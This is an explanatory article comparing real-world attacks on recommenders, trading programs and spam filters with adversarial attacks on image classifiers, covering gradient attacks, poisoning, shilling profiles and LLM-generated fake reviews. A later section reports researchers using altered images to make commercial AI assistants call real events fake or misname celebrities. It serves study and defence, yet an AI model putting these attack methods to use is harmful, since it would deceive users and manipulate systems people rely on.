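# Attacks on Deployed Recommenders, Trading Algorithms and Email Filters, Compared with Attacks on Image Classifiers

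## What it means to attack a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a program that takes its behaviour from examples instead of instructions. To build a spam filter, for example, a training procedure runs through many messages that people have already sorted, and adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly agree with theirs. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attempts to make those answers wrong. Researchers were fooling simple spam filters by 2004, but the field became famous about ten years later, through images altered so slightly that people see no change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that more than 11,000 papers on the subject were posted between 2021 and July 2024.

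People have been attacking recommenders, trading algorithms and email filters outside the laboratory for more than twenty years, mostly for money. A recommender takes in a record of who viewed, bought, played or rated what, and outputs a ranked list, such as the products a shop shows beneath the one on screen. A trading algorithm takes in market data, mainly the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell a security, by price and quantity), and sometimes news text, and places its own orders. An email filter takes in a message with its sender and headers, and classifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes the open-source filter SpamBayes, which scores each word by how often it appeared in spam and in ham (legitimate email) during training. SpamBayes combines the word scores into one score for the message, compares that with two thresholds,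 and files the message as spam, ham or unsure.

All of these systems routinely take input from strangers. Anybody can send an email or open a shopping account, and anybody with a brokerage account can place an order, so an attacker often does not need to break in.

### One decision, from data to feedback

A deployed system is a model in use together with everything around it, including the data collection, hand-written rules, other models, user accounts, and the people who review doubtful cases. Its attack surface is all the points where an outsider can influence it. The easiest way to find these points is to follow a single decision, such as a mail provider's decision about one message.

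The filter's decision depends on data collected long before the message arrives. The provider stores old mail with labels, some of which come from users who press "report spam" or move a message out of the junk folder. An outsider can influence this data by sending mail that will be collected, or by opening accounts and labeling messages in the same way. The provider then trains a model on the data. Outsiders normally cannot access the training code, but the provider has to retrain repeatedly because spam changes. Huang and colleagues saw this periodic retraining as an opening for patient adversaries, who can send mail today to change what the filter lets through next month.

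The sender of an email controls nearly every character of it, but other code strips the formatting and splits the text into words before the model receives it. If that code extracts something different from what the recipient sees on screen, an attacker can exploit the difference. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack of this sort on image recognition, in which the preprocessing step turned the attacker's picture into a different one. The attack fooled the system even though the model correctly labelled the picture it received.

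The model then outputs a score, which the sender normally never sees, and rules turn the score into an action. A message whose score crosses a threshold goes to junk, though a list of trusted senders may override this, and a borderline case may go to a human analyst. An attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account can exploit those rules without changing the message's text. Finally, the recipient opens, deletes or reports the message, and this feedback goes back into the data collection, but the attacker gets much less of it. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if its ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the model reacted to them.

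Real systems have more layers than this sketch. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a researcher at Meta, describe how Facebook stops spam posts. The first layer checks whether a script is doing the posting. The second checks whether the account, or the permission to post, is genuine. The third looks at behaviour: how fast the account acts, what mix of things it does, and how it connects to other users. Only the fourth examines the post's content, and the deep-learning classifiers that research papers usually attack are mainly used there. A spammer has to get past all four layers, and one who fails does not learn which layer was responsible. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly fake may get a lower limit on how often it can post. A separate step then chooses between banning the user, removing the post, showing a puzzle that only humans can solve, and waiting.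 Disguising a post's content therefore deals with only one of several obstacles, though Apruzzese and colleagues caution that this complexity does not make such systems unbeatable.

### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Huang and colleagues describe the contest between attacker and defender as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure *H*, which turns a training set *D* into a model *f* = *H*(*D*). The deployed model receives an input *x* and returns *f*(*x*). The attacker wants *f*(*x*) to differ from the right answer *y*, and can manipulate *x*, *D*, or both.

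Evasion means changing an input *x* so that a finished model *f* misjudges it. The attack leaves *f* unchanged. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" in the hope that the filter has no score for those words.

Poisoning means feeding a system false data that it learns from or stores, so that its later outputs are wrong. A restaurant owner who gets fifty friends to leave five-star ratings poisons the site's rankings. Vassilev and colleagues confine the word to attacks on training, but the wider sense is more useful for deployed systems. Many recommenders, for example, keep a running count of which items the same users view and look it up when needed. Whether updating that count is training is debatable, but an outsider would attack it the same way in either case, by adding false records that lead to wrong outputs later.

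In a system that keeps learning, one act can serve both purposes. A spam message is an input on the day it arrives and may be training data a week later. Vassilev and colleagues make this point about the poisoning incidents they list. In each incident, the attackers acted after the first release and relied on later updates. One incident involved Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and that Microsoft took down within about a day.

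Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its observed outputs. For example, somebody might send thousands of sentences to an online translation service and train a translation program on the results. The copy imitates the original's behaviour but need not share its internal numbers. Extraction is more worrying as preparation for another attack than as a way to steal a product. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that a published extraction of this kind covered one language pair, while a commercial service with over a hundred languages has some 5,000. But an attacker with a decent copy can privately test a thousand disguised inputs on it and send only the best one to the real system.

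How much the attacker knows is separate from what the attacker does. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, like an engineer who tests an employer's spam filter with access to its code, training data and word scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, like a spammer who mails test messages to a private account and checks which folder they land in. Many real attackers fall between the two because they know the model's general design or have similar data.

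An attacker who starts with black-box access can sometimes get closer to white-box access. Raff and colleagues discuss an antivirus product that outsiders could install and take apart, which gave them close to white-box access. Recommenders, trading programs and the large email filters mostly run on their owners' machines, where outsiders cannot take them apart. Even the term "black-box" can overstate an attacker's access, since research papers often assume unlimited tries and a readable answer to each. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, notes that outsiders cannot query such detectors at all.

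Researchers disagree about what counts as an attack. Raff and colleagues leave Tay out of their case studies because the people who corrupted it relied on their own ingenuity rather than an algorithm, but Vassilev and colleagues include it. Including it seems better for studying where deployed systems fail, because the company suffers the same loss whether an optimisation procedure or a few people produced the false data.

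### Three grades of evidence

How much a case proves depends on who carried out the attack and what they attacked. In an in-the-wild attack, someone other than a researcher attacks a system for real gain or to cause real harm. In a live test, researchers attack a system in public use. In an offline experiment, they attack a copy, a public dataset or a simulation.

Several US states used the face-recognition service ID.me to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that in the second half of 2020 the service found more than 80,000 real attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people, though this figure does not show how many worked. In a later case, according to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey got fake driving licences past the service while wearing various wigs, as part of a 2.5 million dollar fraud.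 The attack on the security company Proofpoint's email protection was instead a live test by researchers, who got past it with the help of a copied model. Raff and colleagues rate the resulting risk as low because the researchers did not attack other parts of Proofpoint's detection system.

The research organisation MITRE uses nearly the same grades in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label for each technique: "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced that visitors can now sort the catalogue by this label. A "demonstrated" technique may have worked only on a realistic replica, which would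 make it an offline experiment under the three grades. MITRE's labels also apply to techniques, so a technique can be labelled "realized" because of one incident at one company. The catalogue's case studies need the same care, since they include both real attacks and realistic exercises (MITRE, 2024).

Most of the academic evidence is offline. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks and 20% on real systems. The imbalance may be worse for recommenders. Raff and colleagues note that a 2021 survey of attacks on recommenders documented no practical real-world attack.

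An experiment on a public dataset can show that an attack works against a particular algorithm on that data, but not that it has compromised a company's system. Suppose an experiment adds fifty invented users to a public file of film ratings, and a chosen film rises into most people's top ten. The experimenters picked the algorithm, could read all the ratings, and added all fifty users at once. A company could have refused the registrations or noticed fifty new accounts that favored the same film. It may also have millions of genuine users whose ratings outweigh the false ones, and it may use a different algorithm. The result is still worth knowing, and it is a reason to test a live system.

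Evidence from attacks in the wild can show that something worked against a real company, but often not how, because attackers seldom publish their methods and companies seldom describe their defences. Such evidence is also scarce. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, they found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Some of that scarcity surely reflects who reports incidents, which ones they report and what words they use.

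### Systems that follow fixed rules

Some of the attacked systems, especially in trading, had learned nothing from data. They followed rules written by programmers, such as raising the price by a set amount after each purchase, and those rules changed only when a programmer changed them. Attacks on these systems are not, strictly speaking, adversarial machine learning. They are still relevant to learned models, because an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs usually cannot tell the two kinds of system apart and does not need to. In both cases, the attacker tries something, watches the response, finds a pattern that repeats, and makes money from it.

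Nearly every deployed model also has rules around it. Facebook's layers, for example, mix learned models with hand-written heuristics. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe attacks they developed with full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They often found weaknesses in the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed one recurring fault, in which a model let an invalid input through and later models had to process data outside the range they could handle.

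Fixed rules and learned models differ in how they can be attacked and repaired. A fixed rule has no training data to poison, although false market data can still mislead it while it runs. Once the owner of a rule-based program understands an attack, a programmer can quickly rewrite the line that the attack exploits. A learned model has no such line, so its owner must retrain it or put a rule in front of it.

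## The classic attack on image classifiers

The attack that made adversarial machine learning famous involves one trained image classifier and one picture, without the rules, accounts and reviewers that surround a deployed model. The classifier takes in the picture as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "panda" or "ostrich". The attacker changes these numbers so slightly that a person doesn't notice, but the classifier now gives a wrong label the highest probability. This is called evasion. The original version is a white-box attack, because the attacker uses the model's weights (its internal numbers) to choose the change.

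### The ostrich and the panda

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced the first such pictures for deep networks. They took a photograph and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the photograph that would make the network output that label. They altered randomly chosen photographs until AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

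Random noise of the same size does very little, because the direction of the change matters far more than its size. In tests on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero with a distortion of only about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, yet about half of them still got the right label.

The field's best-known picture comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The network GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 to each pixel value, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Both versions look like the same panda to a person.

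### Maximising the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a quantity called the loss small. The loss *L*(*x*, *y*) is high when the model gives a low probability to the right label *y* of a picture *x*. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large. If *d* is the change and *e* is the most that any one pixel value may move, the attacker's problem is:

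maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), subject to −*e* ≤ *d*ᵢ ≤ *e* for every pixel value *i*

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes this as half of a larger problem, in which the defender looks for weights that keep the average worst-case loss low.

Solving the attacker's half exactly is hopeless for a large network, but Goodfellow and colleagues found a quick approximation. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, so that *g*ᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel value *i* rises. For small changes:

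*L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) ≈ *L*(*x*, *y*) + *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*d*ₙ

The attacker cannot affect the first term. Each of the others contains a single pixel value, so the attacker can choose each *d*ᵢ separately, taking +*e* where *g*ᵢ is positive and −*e* where it is negative. That gives the fast gradient sign method:

*x*′ = *x* + *e*·sign(*g*)

In a picture with only three pixel values and *g* = (2, −0.5, 0.1), the attacker raises the first and third values by *e* and lowers the second by *e*, which increases the loss by about 2.6*e*. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the whole gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also describes a version in which an attacker who wants a particular wrong label *t* instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of *L*(*x*, *t*).

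Steps of 0.007 can change a classifier's output because there are so many of them. A common input size for image networks is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model computes a linear score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results, and the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. If the attacker moves every number by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the score, by a total of 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the score is the log-odds of "gibbon" against "panda", a move from −5 to 5.5 raises the probability of "gibbon" from 0.7% to 99.6%.

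With random signs, most of the contributions cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, a random pattern of the same strength typically moves the score by about 0.027, nearly 400 times less.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at *e* = 0.25, a large value that still leaves the digits legible. Deep networks are not linear overall, but the researchers argued that their parts behave nearly linearly because designers prefer parts that are easy to train.

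*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers another explanation. It examines the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For pictures made of 3,072 numbers, an ordinary network's set for one class varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of that class. A set that large fills most of the space of possible pictures, so nearly every picture lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were harder to attack. This is a correlation, supported by a simplified geometric model, and it is compatible with the linear argument.

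### Taking many small steps

The fast method relies on slopes measured at the original picture, which become less accurate as the picture changes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that one-step attacks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, produced error rates of 63 to 69% at limits from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Raising the limit sixteen-fold therefore helped the attacker very little, presumably because one long step goes beyond the region where the slopes are accurate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method was designed for speed. A refinement by Kurakin and colleagues, which takes several smaller steps, does better.

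That refinement is the basis of projected gradient descent. The attacker repeats:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₜ + *a*·sign(*g*ₜ))

Here *g*ₜ is the gradient at the current picture and *a* is a small step. The projection *P* moves any pixel value that has strayed more than *e* from the original back to the limit. (The name is slightly confusing, since the attacker is climbing the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

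Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, because random starts could miss a rare change that raises the loss much more.

### Attacking a model with secret weights

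An attacker who cannot compute a model's gradient can often use another model's instead. Szegedy and colleagues found that pictures made to fool one network also fooled others with a different design or different training data, a property called transfer. In their digit experiments, between 2% and 87% of the altered digits fooled the second model, depending on the pair of models. The changes were about the smallest that would fool the first model, so an attacker willing to make larger changes could expect more of the digits to fool the second.

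An attacker can use transfer deliberately by computing the change on a substitute model, either an extracted copy of the target or a model trained separately on similar data. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under transferred attacks.

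Alternatively, the attacker can query the target directly. If it returns probabilities, the attacker can nudge one pixel value, see how the probability changes, and estimate one entry of the gradient. Repeating this for every value would take more than 150,000 queries per step on a standard picture, so practical attacks change whole blocks of pixels at random and keep the changes that help. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually toward the original, checking at each step that the label stays wrong. Either method may take thousands of queries.

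Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, object to describing such attacks as needing no knowledge, because the attacker must at least know which kinds of change reach the model. This is trivial for images, where the inputs are the pixels, but not for malware. If a detector watches what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs will not affect the result, however many queries the attacker makes.

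### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Researchers measure a model's resistance to attack by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly no matter which allowed change is made. Nobody can check every allowed change, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures the model still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors.

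RobustBench, the main public ranking, uses a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent, one that searches for the nearest picture the classifier mislabels, and Square, which uses random search without gradients.

Undefended image classifiers have essentially no accuracy under attack. Salvatore and colleagues used an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 94.78% accurate on clean pictures and 0% accurate under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 (eight brightness levels). In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, the accuracy of undefended face classifiers fell from about 95% to zero at almost the same limit.

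The main defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the model throughout training and teaching it the right labels for the altered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings with ordinary classifiers. The table lists the most robust model on each dataset under the usual per-pixel limit. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, in 100 classes.

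| Dataset and limit | Robust accuracy | Same model, clean pictures | Best ordinary model, clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is a big improvement on the 46% of 2017, though the attacks were not identical. Progress on the ranking seems to have stalled since then. When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest model in RobustBench dated from 2024. Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Part of the gap in the table comes from comparing different network designs, but when Bunzel matched designs as closely as possible, the adversarially trained models were still 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on average, depending on the ranking.

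*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a defence that adds randomness to the model's calculations. That figure is not directly comparable with 75.28%. A randomised model's answers vary from run to run, so the test used a variant of AutoAttack that averages over 20 runs to find a useful gradient.

A model can also resist small changes to an image and still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures to which pairs of robust ImageNet models gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time, but the design guaranteed an average of 50%, because exactly one model in each pair could match any given answer. A more informative result is that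 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Road signs, real cars and AI assistants

These figures come from offline experiments, in which the attacker edits the image file. Attacking a camera is harder, because distance, angle and light change every pixel value. The attacker has to find a pattern that works across many views and that a printer can reproduce. Such patterns are usually easy to see, so the attacker relies on people mistaking them for graffiti, wear or advertising.

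Road signs became the standard target. The 2018 RP2 attack used printed stickers to make sign-recognition models misread or miss a sign. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered harmless advertisements and logos so that a model classified them as traffic signs. Both attacks targeted research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving conditions. The attackers had no access to the system's model.

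That result did not generalise well. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger live test on four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from popular brands. The researchers drove them at 5 miles per hour past stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure. The signs carried patterns from three published attacks, including RP2, that aim to make a sign undetectable. None of the original code was public, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks, and they generated each pattern on two substitute models. Of 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research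 models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is memory. In three of the four cars, the system kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed its location, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to succeed every time the camera might detect it. For example, if the camera has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works 90% of the time at each, the sign stays hidden in only about 35% of approaches. But memory helps an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear, because one success is enough.

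The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation does not fit the results. The one car without this memory resisted every attack, and the vulnerable car had it. Differences between the manufacturers' recognition models probably also mattered.

Other driving research finds that an attack can fool a model without affecting the car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which attacks made one component miss objects more than 70% of the time without changing the behaviour of the full driving system. But it also cites road-surface patches that made automated lane-keeping leave the lane faster than a driver could react.

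The image attack has had more success against AI assistants that accept pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a live test from ETH Zurich, used public CLIP models, which convert pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The researchers ran ordinary projected gradient descent on these models to alter each picture until its list resembled that of another picture or phrase. They then gave the altered picture to commercial assistants whose weights they did not have.

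In one test, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news" and asked models whether the events were real. Grok 4.2 called them fake in 97.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 37.5%. In another test, they altered photographs of ten celebrities so that models would mistake them for one another. Four assistants failed to name the real person in 84 to 96% of cases, but named the person the attackers had chosen in only 22 to 54%. The researchers left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of that test because both refuse to identify people in pictures, an output policy that blocked an attack that might otherwise have worked.

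These attackers had a big advantage over the ones with printed signs because they could upload the exact pixels they had computed. They also picked suitable pictures by hand and raised the limit from 8/255 to 32/255 for some pictures with prominent text, so the rates do not apply to arbitrary images. The results are still good evidence that the classic attack works against deployed systems, though not that criminals use it. In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked whether the field had real attacks yet and urged researchers to work on content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers under realistic conditions. The tests on cars and assistants partly meet that goal, but researchers carried out all of them.

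### What the attack takes for granted

The standard version of the image attack rests on four assumptions, which do not always hold for recommenders, trading programs and email filters:

- The model is fixed. Training is over before the attack starts, and the weights do not change in response to the altered picture.
- The attacker changes a single input. Whether the attack works depends on that picture alone, and not on other users, earlier inputs or the account that submitted it.
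- A size limit stands for "a person sees no change". Mądry and colleagues chose the set of allowed changes to capture similarity to the human eye, and *Position* (2025) concedes that researchers knew such limits were a simplified proxy for real security.
- Success is an error rate. The score is the share of test pictures that the model gets wrong, with every mistake counting equally, whatever it costs the victim or earns the attacker.

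## Fake users and ratings in recommenders

In the oldest attack on recommenders, an attacker opens accounts and rates items from them, and the system uses those ratings when it recommends items to other people. Researchers call this shilling, after the accomplice in a crowd who pretends to be a satisfied customer. Its usual purpose is to move an item up other people's lists or to move a competitor's down. Shilling is a form of poisoning because it changes the data the recommender relies on, whereas the classic image attack alters a single input to a fixed model.

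### How one user's ratings affect another's

Collaborative filtering predicts how much somebody will like an item from what other people thought of it. The system does not need to know anything about the item itself. In the neighbour-based version, it finds users whose past ratings resemble those of user *u*, and combines their opinions of item *i*:

*p*ᵤᵢ = *m*ᵤ + Σ *w*ᵤᵥ(*r*ᵥᵢ − *m*ᵥ) / Σ |*w*ᵤᵥ|

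Here *m*ᵤ is *u*'s average rating, *r*ᵥᵢ is the rating that neighbour *v* gave the item, and *w*ᵤᵥ measures how similar *u* and *v* are. The prediction is the user's mean plus the similarity-weighted average of the neighbours' deviations from their own means. Using deviations corrects for people who rate everything highly, so four stars from someone who averages 4.5 counts as slightly negative.

Suppose a user's mean is 3.5, and two real neighbours, each with weight 0.6, rated the item 1 point below their means:

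3.5 + (0.6 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−1)) / (0.6 + 0.6) = 2.5

The system would not recommend this item. Now an attacker adds three fake neighbours with weight 0.7, who each rate it 1.5 above their means:

3.5 + (−1.2 + 3 × 0.7 × 1.5) / (1.2 + 3 × 0.7) = 3.5 + 1.95 / 3.3 ≈ 4.09

The fake users must also give some lower ratings for this to work. An account that gives everything five stars never deviates from its own mean, so it has no influence.

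Many systems count only the *k* most similar users who have rated the item. If *k* is 3 in this example, the fake users displace both real neighbours and the prediction rises to 5. Obscure items are easier to manipulate because few genuine users have rated them, so fake users can more easily fill the *k* places.

Another common version compares items instead of users. It predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's own ratings of similar films, weighted by similarity. Fake users can change which films count as similar, but they cannot change the user's ratings. If the weights are all positive and the user has never rated anything above 4, the prediction cannot exceed 4, however many fake users there are.

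### Building a fake profile

The attacker wants the fake accounts to resemble real users the attacker doesn't know. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the rated items in a fake profile into the target, selected items and filler items. The target gets the highest rating, or the lowest if the attacker wants to demote it. Filler items make the account look like an ordinary user's. Selected items are optional, and the attacker picks them to make the account resemble particular users.

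The traditional attacks differ mainly in how they fill in the rest of the profile:

- In a random attack, the filler items get random ratings scattered around the average of all ratings in the system.
- In an average attack, each filler item gets a rating close to that item's own average. The account then agrees with general opinion item by item, which makes it similar to more people. Many sites display these averages.
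- In a bandwagon attack, the selected items are very popular ones, and they get top ratings. Most people have rated a few blockbusters and liked them, so the account overlaps with a large part of the audience. The attacker only needs to know what is popular.

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested the random and average attacks on ratings from MovieLens, their research group's film recommender. The data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, on a scale from 1 to 5. They chose 22 target films, from unreleased titles to old favourites, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. They ran each combination of attack, purpose and number of fake users against both a user-based and an item-based algorithm, for a total of 24 experiments.

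Lam and Riedl's user-based algorithm gave little weight to neighbours who had few films in common with the user, so the fake users rated every film in the catalogue. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide the attack or limit the effort it took, because they wanted to know whether an operator would notice even a crude one.

Against the user-based algorithm, 100 fake users running the average attack raised the predictions for the target films by 1.30 points, compared with 0.83 for the random attack. The effect on recommendations was much larger. Before the attack, the target films together filled 0.57 places in the average user's top 40. The average attack increased that by 1,918%, to about 11.5 places, with fake accounts equal to only 1.3% of the user base.

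The item-based algorithm was less affected. The same average attack raised its predictions by 0.47 points, and the random attack raised them by just 0.07. Even after the most successful push, the average top-40 list contained less than one target film. Unexpectedly, adding 100 random-attack users who gave the target films the lowest rating made the algorithm recommend those films more often, which Lam and Riedl could not fully explain. An attacker who could not see the algorithm might therefore have promoted a competitor's product while trying to demote it.

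No attack increased the system's average prediction error by more than 0.023 points. Designers often treat a difference of that size as meaningful when comparing algorithms, but an operator watching the average error from week to week would probably not suspect anything, because the attacks hardly affected predictions for the other 3,382 films.

### Optimising the fake ratings

Matrix factorisation replaces neighbours with short lists of learned numbers. The model gives each user a vector **u** and each item a vector **v**, and predicts a rating by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training looks for the vectors that minimise

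Σ (*r* − **u**·**v**)² + λ Σ (|**u**|² + |**v**|²)

where the first sum covers all known ratings *r*, and the second discourages extreme values.

For example, the first number in each vector might track a taste for action films and the second a taste for romance. A user with the vector (2, 0.5) and a film with the vector (0.3, 1) give a prediction of 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1. If fake users who rate action films highly also rate this one highly, training raises the film's first number. If it rises to 1.6, the same user's prediction becomes 3.7, even though the attacker hasn't touched that user's data.

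The attacker could guess at good profiles, as in the bandwagon attack, or calculate them. Let *X* be the real ratings and *F* the fake ones. The attacker's problem is:

choose *F* to minimise *A*(θ\*), where θ\* minimises the training loss on *X* and *F* together

*A* is low when the trained model recommends the target to many people. This nested problem is harder than the one in the image attack because every change to *F* also changes the model, so the attacker has to retrain a substitute model, or approximate the retraining, at each step. An image attacker works against a fixed model and can immediately see how it responds to a changed pixel. The recommender attacker must also keep the profiles plausible, with whole-number ratings and a limited number of items.

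*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) solves this with projected gradient descent, the standard image attack, applied to fake profiles instead of pixels. Because a target item that has little in common with people's interests is hard to promote directly, the method also looks for a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to the chosen audience. The fake users interact with both items, so the model learns to recommend the trigger and to treat the target as related to it.

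The method's main appeal is that it needs few fake accounts. Mao and colleagues argue that earlier attacks needed fake accounts equal to at least 1% of the user base, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. They tested 0.1% and 0.05%, which meant ten and five fake users on a dataset of Amazon book purchases and ratings. The target item appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the intended audience with ten fake users and 0.38% with five, compared with zero in both cases for an earlier attack.

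These effects are small. The audience was one of ten clusters of similar users, and the percentages in the main results for this dataset are all consistent with a cluster of 1,050 people, in which case 1.14% would be 12 people. When Mao and colleagues chose the audience at random, the rate fell to 0.40%. The advantage over the earlier attack also looks less clear than the main results suggest. In a later experiment with apparently the same settings, the earlier attack reached 0.31% instead of zero. The attack with the intermediate step still did better, at 0.74%, so the step probably helps, but results with ten fake users vary a lot.

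An attacker can also use fewer fake users by putting more effort into each profile. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) reports an attack with one fake user, who interacts with up to 50 items. On one dataset, the attack put the target item in the top 50 recommendations for 19.4% of users of an item-based recommender, compared with 26.2% for 50 fake users built the same way. Against a factorisation model on the same data, the single fake user reached only 0.7% of users. An attacker who does not know which algorithm a company uses cannot tell which result to expect.

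### Profiles written by language models

Several recent attacks generate fake profiles by imitating real ones. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained one network to produce fake users from samples of real ones and another to tell the two apart, so that the first would learn to fool the second. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) extended the method to recommenders that use side features, which are attributes other than ratings, as well as the ratings themselves.

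Yang and colleagues added written reviews to fake profiles. Their system, RAGAN, uses real profiles as templates and learns to produce similar ratings. For each rated product, it finds products whose pictures look similar and retrieves real reviews that gave them the same number of stars. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash then writes a review to match the rating, using the retrieved reviews and a randomly chosen point of view, such as that of a buyer who cares about price. A copied recommender estimates how well the profiles work, a detector estimates how fake they look, and RAGAN adjusts them to work better and look more real.

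In a test on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, with fake users equal to 3% of the population, RAGAN put the target item in the top 10 recommendations for 63.1% of users. A random attack achieved 26.5% and a bandwagon attack 29.7%. Against LightGCN, a model that passes information along a graph of users and items, RAGAN achieved 25.7%, the random attack 6.0% and the bandwagon attack 7.2%.

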